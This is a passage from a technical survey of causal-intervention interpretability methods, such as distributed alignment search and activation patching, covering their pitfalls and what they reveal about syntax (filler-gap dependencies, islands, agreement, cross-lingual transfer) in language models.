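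The researcher also needs a hypothesis about the algorithm, for example that the network first computes whether the subject is singular and then selects the verb. Training adjusts the map so that each swap makes the network produce the output the algorithm would give if its intermediate result came from the source. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which this works.

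Sutter and colleagues prove that if nothing restricts the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output follows from at least one activation.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
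5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second condition almost certainly holds for a Transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result is possible. Since every input has its own activation, an unrestricted map can determine the input from the activation, compute any step of any algorithm for it, and store the answer in the numbers that the researcher will swap. After the swap, the inverse map can return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

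The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Training might not find the map, and the map might not work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They used a small neural network as the map and tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The sentences were like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was the first or the second name and chooses the other one.

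Only the two larger models learned this task. Yet the map reached near-perfect accuracy in models of every size with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes the network solves the task. In a small network for comparing pairs of objects, a similar map exceeded 80% accuracy with random weights, where guessing would give 50%. In the trained version of that network, linear maps worked much better in the first layer than in the third, but the difference disappeared with the flexible map. A researcher who used the flexible map would therefore learn little about where the network makes its comparisons.

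Linear maps gave more plausible results on the sentences with names. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy came close to perfect only late in training, and it rose roughly along with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but that they can't formally justify the intuition.

Restricting the map to linear functions helps only if the network encodes the feature linearly. Suppose that two numbers in an activation are each 1 or −1, and that later layers compute whether they have the same sign. The base is $(1,1)$, so the signs match. A swap from either $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ should make them differ. No single direction works for both sources, because $(1,-1)$ requires a direction closer to the second number's axis and $(-1,1)$ requires one closer to the first number's. A researcher who searched for one direction would wrongly conclude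 that the network doesn't represent whether the signs match. With a flexible map, the researcher would find this feature, but might find it just as easily in a network with random weights.

### A part that does more than the whole

Even a single linear direction can be too flexible if training keeps rewarding larger effects. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report that DAS typically scores two to three times as high on CausalGym as patching the whole activation. They prove that if an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole.

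Swapping along a learned direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the direction has isolated the feature more cleanly. Suppose that swapping the whole activation shifts the log odds of "are" over "is" by 4, and that swapping only the part along the learned direction shifts them by 10. Swapping everything else must then shift them by about −6. When the model reads the source sentence normally, all the parts change together and the shift is only 4. The additional 6 appears because the researcher changed one part and left the rest alone.

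Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, movie reviews that call for either "terrible" or "great". Patching along a DAS direction shifted the log odds three times as far as replacing the entire review. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. They then changed only the objective used to train the direction, making it target the effect of replacing the input instead of rewarding larger shifts. Most of the excess disappeared, so it came largely from the objective and not from the network.

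### Pathways that are normally inactive

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way in which a direction can do more than the whole. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$. It computes three hidden values and combines them:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x)\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

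Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so that the hidden values are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. A swap along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves out the third value entirely, gives:

$$b^{*}=(1,0,1)+\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2}=(3,2,1)$$

The output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as the source would produce, but the third value is still 1. The difference in the disconnected value has changed the dormant value to 2, which no input does. If the researcher instead replaces the first two values completely, the result is $(5,0,1)$ and the output stays at 1.

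Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in a real model, the small version of GPT-2. They tested it on sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right next word is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction that encodes the order of the two names at each of two places in layer 8. One was the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads and adds to. The other was inside the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task. It reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside the MLP have no effect on its output.

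The table shows how much each swap reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone on average. Above 100%, GPT-2 tends to prefer the wrong name, as it should after a successful swap.

| What the swap replaced | MLP: reduction | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
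| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of the direction | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part of the direction | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the residual stream, the learned direction works about as well without its disconnected part. In the MLP, removing the part that can't affect the output destroys most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction works through a dormant pathway. They tested it on new names, objects and sentence templates, so memorised examples can't explain the result. They even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

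Several developers of DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it also rejects plainly genuine directions. In the small network, $(0,0,1)$ is the genuine direction. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and swapping along that direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

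The swap formula requires a direction of length one, but this calculation uses the vector $(0,0.4,0.2)$, whose length is about 0.45. With the length corrected, the output is 5 and the test accepts the genuine direction. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that the correction would make the discrepancy larger, but the correction removes it. However, the corrected test also accepts the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both candidates reduce to it once their disconnected parts are removed. Although this small network shows how a swap can mislead, we can't use it to judge whether the test works.

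Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task like this one, so a single component that removes almost half of the preference is important. GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction would bring that down to about 6 to 1. This is a large shift for a component that has almost no effect when the researcher patches all of it.

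In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that make GPT-2 XL output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This result is less convincing because they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that any direction that makes the model output "Rome" would pass such a test, whatever it encodes. They recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

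The reply also argues more broadly that "illusion" is the wrong word. Activations normally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that reflects some of this variation can still be a real property of the network. That seems fair if the claim is only that the direction exists and can change the output. But the −8% for the whole activation is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 normally uses this MLP to pass on the order of the names. The two sides may not be far apart in practice, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

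### Activations the model never produces

The swap in the small network created hidden values that no input could produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* argues that this is common. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first number of $(1,0)$ with the second number of $(0,1)$, both on the circle's edge, gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle. In experiments, activations also moved away from their natural distribution when researchers added the average difference between two classes, used Boundless DAS, or rebuilt activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as combinations of many features.

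An unnatural activation does no harm if the computation in later layers isn't affected by what is unusual about it. The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that stay inactive for natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. The study gives an example of a network with three units that answers "class A" if any unit is active. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B activation changes the answer to A, but only by activating the third unit. Adding it to another class-B activation changes the answer by activating the first unit, which is also active for some natural class-A inputs. The answers alone don't distinguish the two cases.

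An intervention can also change the model's behavior only in contexts other than the one tested. In an extended version of the example, the altered activation gives class A in some contexts but class C in others, including contexts where no natural activation would give C. Researchers can't rule this out completely because they can't test every context.

One remedy is to penalise DAS during training for moving activations away from natural ones that encode the intended value. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty kept activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. But the penalty applies to harmless and harmful departures alike, and the study offers no general method for telling them apart.

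Such a method is hard to evaluate, because in an unmodified model nobody knows which swaps succeeded for the right reason. To create cases where this is known, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test sentence, so the models answer as before, but they become active when an intervention pushes the activations beyond their natural range. After each intervention, they switched the pathways off. If the expected answer disappeared, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

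They ran 1,405,500 interventions in all. Those with planted pathways covered two tasks, subject-verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet") and gendered pronouns ("The king from Paris said that"). Liu and Chen then asked how well various detectors could pick out the wrong-mechanism successes. One detector measures how far the altered activation is from the nearest natural one. Another looks at what happens later in the network:

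1. Record the range of each later neuron on natural sentences that lead to the same answer.
2. Repeat the intervention, but force each later neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

If most of the preference disappears, the answer probably depended on unnatural activity. A stricter version of this test first moves the later activations towards the nearest natural ones, which can also detect unusual combinations of neurons.

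The table gives the results for agreement as AUCs, where 0.5 is chance. A pathway is obvious if at least one neuron leaves its natural range, and subtle if every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unnatural.

| Model | Distance, obvious pathways | Range test, obvious pathways | Range test, subtle pathways | Stricter test, subtle pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
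| Pythia-1.4B | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Distance from natural activations was close to useless for telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. In Qwen, and in every model on the pronoun task, the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations. The range test did well on obvious pathways, but those are what it is built to detect, so its scores on subtle pathways are a better guide. On the pronoun task in Qwen, both versions of the test scored at or below chance on subtle pathways. The scores for obvious pathways in GPT-2 come from only 14 to 27 wrong-mechanism successes of each type.

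DAS also often relied on the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with obvious pathways, those pathways supplied most of the preference in 81% to 100% of its successes on pronouns. For agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 46% to 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen also tried a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers, but only on GPT-2. It reduced the share on pronouns from nearly all to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time.

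To find out how often such pathways occur without being planted, Liu and Chen applied the range test to unmodified models, where it flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods. It flagged more when they barred DAS from using either the direction it had originally found or the main direction of variation. In Qwen, 49 of the 154 agreement successes then depended on out-of-range activity. These results are reassuring about obvious pathways but not about subtle ones, because the same test had caught at most 2.6% of the successes that went through planted subtle pathways.

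### Real causes that a swap misses

An intervention can also have no effect even though the model uses the information it changes. If the model stores the subject's number in two places and either is enough to choose the verb, swapping it in one place may change nothing. Makelov and colleagues also mention backup components, which normally do little but become active and compensate when an intervention changes or disables another component.

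Intervening on one component can also mislead when the model spreads information over several. Wu and colleagues trained a separate DAS direction on each attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 to see which head carried the order of the names. Intervening on any single head flipped no answers, but intervening on a direction in the layer's combined attention output flipped about 48%. Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs of movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone in an early layer had only about half the effect of patching the whole layer.

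A failed swap at one place is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. To address this, Tanyel and Ayvaz also measure how much each position adds when they patch it together with another one. Compensation complicates the range test too. Later components may respond to the restriction itself, and then the amount of preference lost is a poor estimate of how much the answer depended on unnatural activity.

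### Checks on a successful swap

No single check catches all of these failures, but most are cheap once the experiment is running. For a direction that seems to encode whether the subject is singular, a researcher could use the following:

| Check | What the researcher does | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | Tests the direction on sentences with new nouns and verbs | A map that has memorised its training examples |
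| Arbitrary labels | Trains the same method to produce "dog" and "give" | A method that can force any output |
| New labels for the same feature | Finds the direction with "is" and "are", then tests it on "has" and "have" | A direction that only promotes two particular words |
| Unrelated phenomena | Tests whether the swap changes the choice between "he" and "she" | A swap that transfers or disrupts more than the subject's number |
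| Untrained model | Repeats the whole procedure with random weights | A map that learns the task itself |
| Restricted map | Repeats the search with a linear map or a single direction | A map that carries out the algorithm for the network |
| Whole activation | Patches everything at the same place | An effect that the rest of the activation normally cancels |
| Unnatural activations | Keeps later neurons within their natural ranges | A pathway that is normally inactive |

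Held-out items are essential, but they don't catch every misleading result. They showed that the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues failed when the test sentences contained new names. They didn't reveal the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2, because a dormant pathway can work equally well for every name, but patching the whole activation did.

The success of an intervention in an untrained model shows how much the method can achieve when the model has learned nothing. The result in the trained model may still be correct, but only its improvement over this baseline counts as evidence of learning. Restricting the method to linear maps lowers the baseline but may miss features that the network doesn't encode linearly.

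The test with new labels is especially useful for grammar, because an agreement rule should apply to many verbs. If intervening on a direction learned from "is" and "are" also changes the model's prediction from "has" to "have", the direction is much more likely to encode the subject's number. If the prediction doesn't change, the researcher should patch the whole activation on the same sentences before rejecting the direction. The model may store the information for "has" and "have" somewhere else, in which case patching the whole activation will have no effect either.

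## What interventions have shown about grammar in language models

An acceptability score can show that a model handles both questions and relative clauses correctly, but not whether it handles them in the same way. Since 2025, several groups have tested this with interventions. They learn an intervention that changes a model's predictions in one construction, apply it to another, and check whether it changes the predictions there too.

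### One direction for seven constructions

"I wonder what the lion ate" contains an embedded question, and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" is a cleft, which uses "it was" to single out one part of the sentence. In both, the object of "ate" comes before the verb instead of after it, so linguists usually treat them as examples of the same filler-gap dependency. A model could have learned one general dependency or a separate pattern for each construction, and its acceptability scores might be the same either way.

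Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this with seven constructions. Each pair has one opening with a filler and one without:

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked → full stop | I know that the man liked → him |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked → full stop | I wonder if the man liked → him |
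| Direct question | Who did the man like → question mark | Did the man like → him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → full stop | It was clear that the man liked → the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → was | That the man liked → it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked → full stop | Actually, the man liked → the boy |

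They used DAS to learn a direction from some of the constructions, then swapped activations along it in a construction that had not been used to learn it. They did this in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, at every layer and every position from the filler onwards.

One control was subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The boy that the man liked" and "The boys that the man liked". The distance is similar, but the choice between "is" and "are" doesn't depend on a gap. The other control used the same output words without any filler. "Last night some man ran" should be followed by a full stop, and "Yesterday that boy liked" by "him". A direction that merely made full stops more likely would do well on this control.

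At every position in the single-clause sentences, the directions had a significantly larger effect on the held-out constructions than on either control, and the results were similar in all three models. This is good evidence that the models represent something common to these constructions.

The directions also carried information about the filler's animacy. When Boguraev and colleagues learned a direction from sentences with "who" and tested it on sentences with "what", it had less effect, even within the same construction. At the verb, the smallest model's average log odds-ratio was about 11.2 when the training and test sentences matched in animacy and 6.9 when they didn't. Animacy has no such role in standard accounts of filler-gap dependencies. Part of the difference may come from the output words, since the sentences about people usually continue with "him" and those about objects with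 "it".

Directions from common constructions tended to work more widely, and rare constructions responded more to directions from other constructions. In 16,622 English sentences from the web, Boguraev and colleagues counted 308 embedded questions but only six pseudo-clefts, and pseudo-clefts responded especially strongly. They suggest that training includes too few examples of rare constructions for a model to develop separate mechanisms for them, so it reuses those of similar, more common ones.

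Two of the seven constructions don't fit this pattern. Relative clauses were the most common, with 504 examples, but directions learned from them worked poorly on the other constructions. Topicalisation was as rare as the pseudo-cleft but responded little to directions learned from other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues point out that both differ from the rest in several ways, which could plausibly explain the exceptions. But seven constructions are too few to separate the effect of frequency from that of similarity.

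Boguraev and colleagues also tested directions from single-clause sentences on sentences with two clauses, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked at "who", "the" and "nurse", where a left-to-right model can't yet tell that a second clause is coming. The effect dropped at "said", then gradually recovered, and was clearly above chance at "liked". In their introduction, they call this evidence that the mechanism doesn't extend across clause boundaries. The recovery at "liked" better fits their conclusion, where they say only that the transfer was not strong.

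### The attention heads behind filler-gap dependencies

A shared direction doesn't prove that the same parts of the model produce it in each construction, because different attention heads could write the same information into the residual stream. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka therefore patched individual heads and MLP blocks. They used three Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They kept the seven constructions but used a larger vocabulary and allowed several possible output words. As a control, they used a factual prompt, where changing "Paris" to "Rome" in "Paris is the capital of" should change the output from "France" to "Italy".

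In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same three heads stood out in all seven constructions. Two are in layer 7 and one is in layer 9, counting from zero. They carry information from the filler to the last token before the gap. The control sentences gave a different pattern. Kumon and Yanaka also found these three heads at work in 20 sentences from ordinary web text. The other models also used a small group of heads across the constructions.

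For negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever", by contrast, the most important heads and layers varied from one context to another. Kumon and Yanaka compared eight contexts that allow these words, including negation, conditionals, questions and superlatives. "Some" is often possible in these contexts too, so they measured how much a swap changed the probability of "any" instead of comparing the two words. They suggest that the heads and layers varied because where negative polarity items can appear depends on meaning as well as syntax. An acceptability test might not reveal this difference between the two phenomena, because a model could score equally well on both.

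They then used acceptability scoring to check the three filler-gap heads. They multiplied the heads' activations by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and measured accuracy on the BLiMP pairs whose two sentences have the same number of tokens. Factors above 1 improved accuracy on the filler-gap sets, except where it was already near the maximum. Accuracy improved even on sets with gaps in subject position, although the patching experiments had used only object gaps.

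Accuracy also rose for islands, binding, quantifiers and negative polarity items, and for agreement when a distractor came between the subject and the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these heads may help the model follow hierarchical structure in general. Scaling three randomly chosen heads in the same way would help show whether the broad improvement is specific to these three.

Kumon and Yanaka also trained DAS on their own pairs. The directions it learned largely failed on sentences with new vocabulary and new templates, whereas activation patching gave consistent results on both sets. This weakens the evidence from Boguraev and colleagues' study, because the constructions in that study share much of their vocabulary. But activation patching, which can't overfit in this way because it needs no training, also suggests a shared mechanism for filler-gap dependencies.

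### Islands that block a gap to varying degrees

English speakers normally can't front a phrase from only one of two coordinated verb phrases, which makes coordination a type of island. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. But "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, and other examples fall in between. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) studied this variation by scoring a set of sentences and then intervening on the same ones.

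They took human ratings from an experiment by Abigail Fergus and colleagues, in which 442 people judged questions such as "What did she bake cookies and win?" on a scale from 1 to 7. They turned 33 of these into embedded questions, because a sentence like "I know what she baked cookies and won" can be paired naturally with one that uses "that" instead of "what". For each one they generated 400 pairs and computed the wh-licensing interaction, which measures how strongly "what" makes a model expect a gap.

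Across 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, the correlation between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. Here are five examples, with the scores of the three models that Boguraev and Mahowald went on to study:

| Verb phrases | People | GPT-2 | Pythia-410M | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
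| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

These come from 16 items that Boguraev and Mahowald selected partly because people and models agreed on them, so they look tidier than the full set.

Boguraev and Mahowald tested whether models process sentences with "looked down and saw" as ordinary filler-gap sentences or have learned them separately, which the scores can't show. They learned a direction in the models' activations from simple pairs like "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got", then swapped activations along it in the coordinated sentences. The swap had more effect on items where the model assigned a higher probability to a gap. They conclude that the models use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism in coordinated sentences too, and that islands block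 it to varying degrees.

Part of this correlation follows from how the measures are defined. Suppose a model makes "the" ten times as probable as a full stop in the "that" version, and the full stop five times as probable as "the" in the "what" version. With natural logarithms, the wh-licensing interaction is $\ln(10\times5)\approx3.9$. A swap that made the model treat the first sentence exactly like the second would also have a log odds-ratio of 3.9, because the two formulas would then be the same.

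When the interaction is close to zero, even a perfect swap has almost no effect, whether the island blocked the filler-gap mechanism or the mechanism was never active. The results for the acceptable items are more informative. If the models handled "looked down and saw" by an unrelated mechanism, a direction learned from simple clauses should have had little effect there.

To look for the block itself, Boguraev and Mahowald used an unusual kind of pair:

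| | Opening | Next word in training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | \*I saw what she baked cookies and won | the |
| Source | I saw what she looked down and saw | full stop |

As in BLiMP, one member of each pair is acceptable and the other is not, but the openings also differ before the predicted word, so a researcher can swap activations between them. The unacceptable opening has no grammatical continuation, so Boguraev and Mahowald swapped in one direction only, to make the model treat an unacceptable item as acceptable. They trained on six items of each type at a time and tested on the other two. The swaps worked on the held-out items even after the researchers subtracted the effect of a control trained with reversed labels. Items of intermediate acceptability, which were left out of training, also tended to fall between the acceptable and unacceptable items along the learned direction.

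It is less clear what the direction encodes. A noun object comes just before "and" in all eight unacceptable items, while seven of the eight acceptable ones have a particle or adverb there, such as "down" or "home". A simple classifier could sort all 16 items correctly from GloVe vectors of the first verb phrase alone. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that the direction might reflect a surface property, such as whether the first verb takes an object.

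They also used the direction they found at "and" in GPT-2 to form a hypothesis about English. They measured where 100,000 short passages from old books on Project Gutenberg fell along it. The "and" in "crept up and stolen" and the "to" in "sat down to make" were near the acceptable end. The "and" in "meat and bread" was near the other end, along with "or" and "nor". They propose that "and" has one representation when it connects steps in an event and another when it joins items in a list. Here too, the words before "and" could explain much of the pattern. They leave it to later experiments to test whether people make the same distinction.

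### Transfer between languages

All of these experiments used English. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model handles the same construction the same way in different languages. They tested number agreement in 12 languages, pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") in 13, and filler-gap dependencies in seven, covering 15 languages in all. The four models they tested have between 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters.

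To study number agreement, researchers learned a direction in the model's activations from English pairs like "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". They then swapped the activations along that direction between "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola" to see whether the model's predicted verb changed from "è" to "sono". They did the same for every other combination of languages.

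Transfer between languages was significantly higher than in two controls for every construction, model and position. One control replaced the expected words with translations of "dog" and "give", and the other applied each direction to a different construction. Minimal-pair scores can show that a model has learned agreement in both English and Italian, but not that a change learned in one language also works in the other.

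Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues also tested the directions with new grammatical outputs, such as "has" and "have". Number agreement passed this test, but for filler-gap dependencies most comparisons with the "dog" and "give" control were not significant. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of languages. The evidence for a shared number direction is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shared filler-gap direction. Even for number, the test changes only the end of the sentence and takes the openings from the same templates. Kumon and Yanaka found that DAS directions can fail on new templates.

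Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues measured similarity with a database of each language's syntactic features. When two languages were one standard deviation further apart, the log odds-ratio was 0.32 to 1.04 lower, depending on the construction and position. Belonging to the same language family made a less consistent difference.

Languages with similar syntax also tend to have related words and share tokens, and the study can't separate these influences. Shared tokens can't explain all of the transfer, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

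In mGPT, the one model with public training data, some languages both supplied directions that worked well in other languages and responded well to directions from them. These "hub" languages tended to be syntactically close to the others, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. Being a hub correlated only weakly with the amount of training data for two of the constructions (about 0.2), but the correlation was 0.72 for pronoun gender, so the amount of data may matter there. Each correlation is based on only seven to 13 languages.

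Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues compared directions, not the components that produce them. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) describes how to compare the components by patching each attention head in turn and correlating the effects between languages.

### Units shared by several kinds of agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used BLiMP's pairs to study seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They defined a unit as a single number in the residual stream. For each of the 67 BLiMP sets, they selected the 1% of units whose size at the last token differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they split a set in half and repeated the selection on each half, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same in both halves.

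They then measured how many of the selected units different sets had in common. Two random selections would share about 1%.

| Sets compared | Average share of units in common |
|---|---|
| Two sets on determiner-noun agreement | 69% |
| Two sets on subject-verb agreement | 40% |
| Two sets on reflexive agreement | 23% |
| Two sets on different kinds of agreement | 15% to 23% |
| One set on agreement and one on another phenomenon | 6% to 8% |

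No unit appeared in all 67 selections in any model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models, but that the models have no general-purpose syntax units.

They also replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with one that made the meaning odd, and selected the units that responded to the change. Of these units, 13% were also agreement units, not far below the 15% to 23% overlap between different kinds of agreement. That overlap is therefore less impressive, since some units may respond to anything unexpected.

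Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the models use the selected units by setting those units to zero and measuring BLiMP accuracy on new pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points, ranging from 0.8 in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma 3, compared with an average of 1.7 points for random units. But when they set the units to an average value instead, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones, so most of that drop was not specific to the selected units.

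These experiments also don't show that the shared units have the same function in each kind of agreement. A more direct test would be to disable the units selected for subject-verb agreement and see whether the model gets worse at determiner-noun agreement.

In Gemma, the English agreement units overlapped by 10% with the Russian ones and by only 2% with the Chinese ones. Across 57 languages, the overlap for subject-verb agreement grew with syntactic similarity. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues found the same pattern with a very different method. Finding it with both methods makes it more likely that syntactic similarity, or something correlated with it, affects what a model shares between languages.

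### How general the mechanisms are

The studies suggest that language models have mechanisms that cover a family of related constructions but not the whole of syntax. Directions for filler-gap dependencies work in several constructions but have much less effect on agreement. In the Pythia model where Kumon and Yanaka found their three heads, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces subject-verb agreement to one other head, in layer 13, which carries the subject's number to the place where the model predicts the verb.

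Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that no units serve all of syntax, and they contrast this with the first study by Boguraev and colleagues, which found a mechanism that several filler-gap constructions share. The two results are compatible, because such a mechanism need not serve the rest of syntax. A search for single units may also miss a direction that spans many units.

Kumon and Yanaka's scaling experiment is harder to reconcile with separate mechanisms, because amplifying three heads helped with many kinds of grammar. Perhaps a head can carry several kinds of information between tokens, which other parts of the model use for different rules.

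In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) also found a small part of the network that matters for grammar in general. Each neuron in an MLP block first adds up its weighted inputs. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they chose the 1% of neurons in each layer whose totals had the most unusual distribution. Replacing all of these neurons' negative totals with zero sharply reduced accuracy on BLiMP.

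As a control, Kong and colleagues did the same to many more ordinary neurons, between 20% and 50% of each layer, until the model predicted text equally poorly overall. This left grammar largely intact but did more harm than changing the selected neurons on eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions and reading comprehension. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate on these tests rose by about 11 points with the control and by about 4 with the selected neurons. Grammar therefore seems to depend unusually heavily on a small group of neurons, although different neurons in the group may serve different rules.

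Nearly all the models in these intervention studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B is one exception, and *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports interventions on subject-verb agreement along a single direction in models up to Qwen2.5-32B. Larger models may organise grammar differently. Kumon and Yanaka found that Pythia and Gemma models with more layers handled filler-gap dependencies in earlier layers, though the mechanism was still shared.

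Most of the sentences come from templates because interventions need closely matched pairs. Kumon and Yanaka's 20 natural sentences are a small exception. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that the units they selected with BLiMP overlapped with those selected with other test sets, including the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues.

Graichen and colleagues counted 140 papers on the internal mechanisms behind syntax in Transformers, most of which examine only fully trained models. Kumon and Yanaka also looked at earlier stages of training, and *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) does so for models trained on roughly as much text as a child hears. In Pythia 1B, patching the residual stream in embedded questions had nearly its final effect by step 4,000 of 143,000. In the much rarer pseudo-clefts, the effect was still below its final level at step 10,000. The model developed the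 same mechanism for both constructions, but took longer for the rarer one.

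## Tracing grammatical knowledge back to the training objective and data

Complexity or some other factor could make pseudo-clefts both rare and hard to learn, so their rarity may not be why Pythia took longer to learn them.

Similarly, a test of a finished model doesn't show why the model learned what it did. If a model passes minimal pairs like the senators example, and swapping the subject's number in its activations changes the verb, it has learned something about agreement. The cause may be its training objective (how well it predicts missing or following text), the amount of text, particular sentences in that text, or the design of the network. Repeating the test with random weights, as Finlayson and colleagues did, can show that training made the difference, but not which part of training.

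Researchers can find out when an ability appeared by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers save during training. To find out why it appeared, they have to change the objective or the data, train a new model and compare it with the original.

### When a mechanism appears

Arora and colleagues followed two of the CausalGym tasks through the training of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. One task pairs "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which calls for "any", with the same opening beginning "The", which calls for "some". In the finished model, information about the negation moves along the sentence in steps. It reaches "that" in the early layers, "has" in the middle layers and "landed" in the later ones, where the model uses it to predict "any". These steps developed one after another:

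| Training step | Where a swap changed the prediction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | At the first word, in all but the last layer, and at "landed" |
| 2,000 | Also at "has" in the middle layers; at the first word only in early layers |
| 3,000 | Also at "that" |

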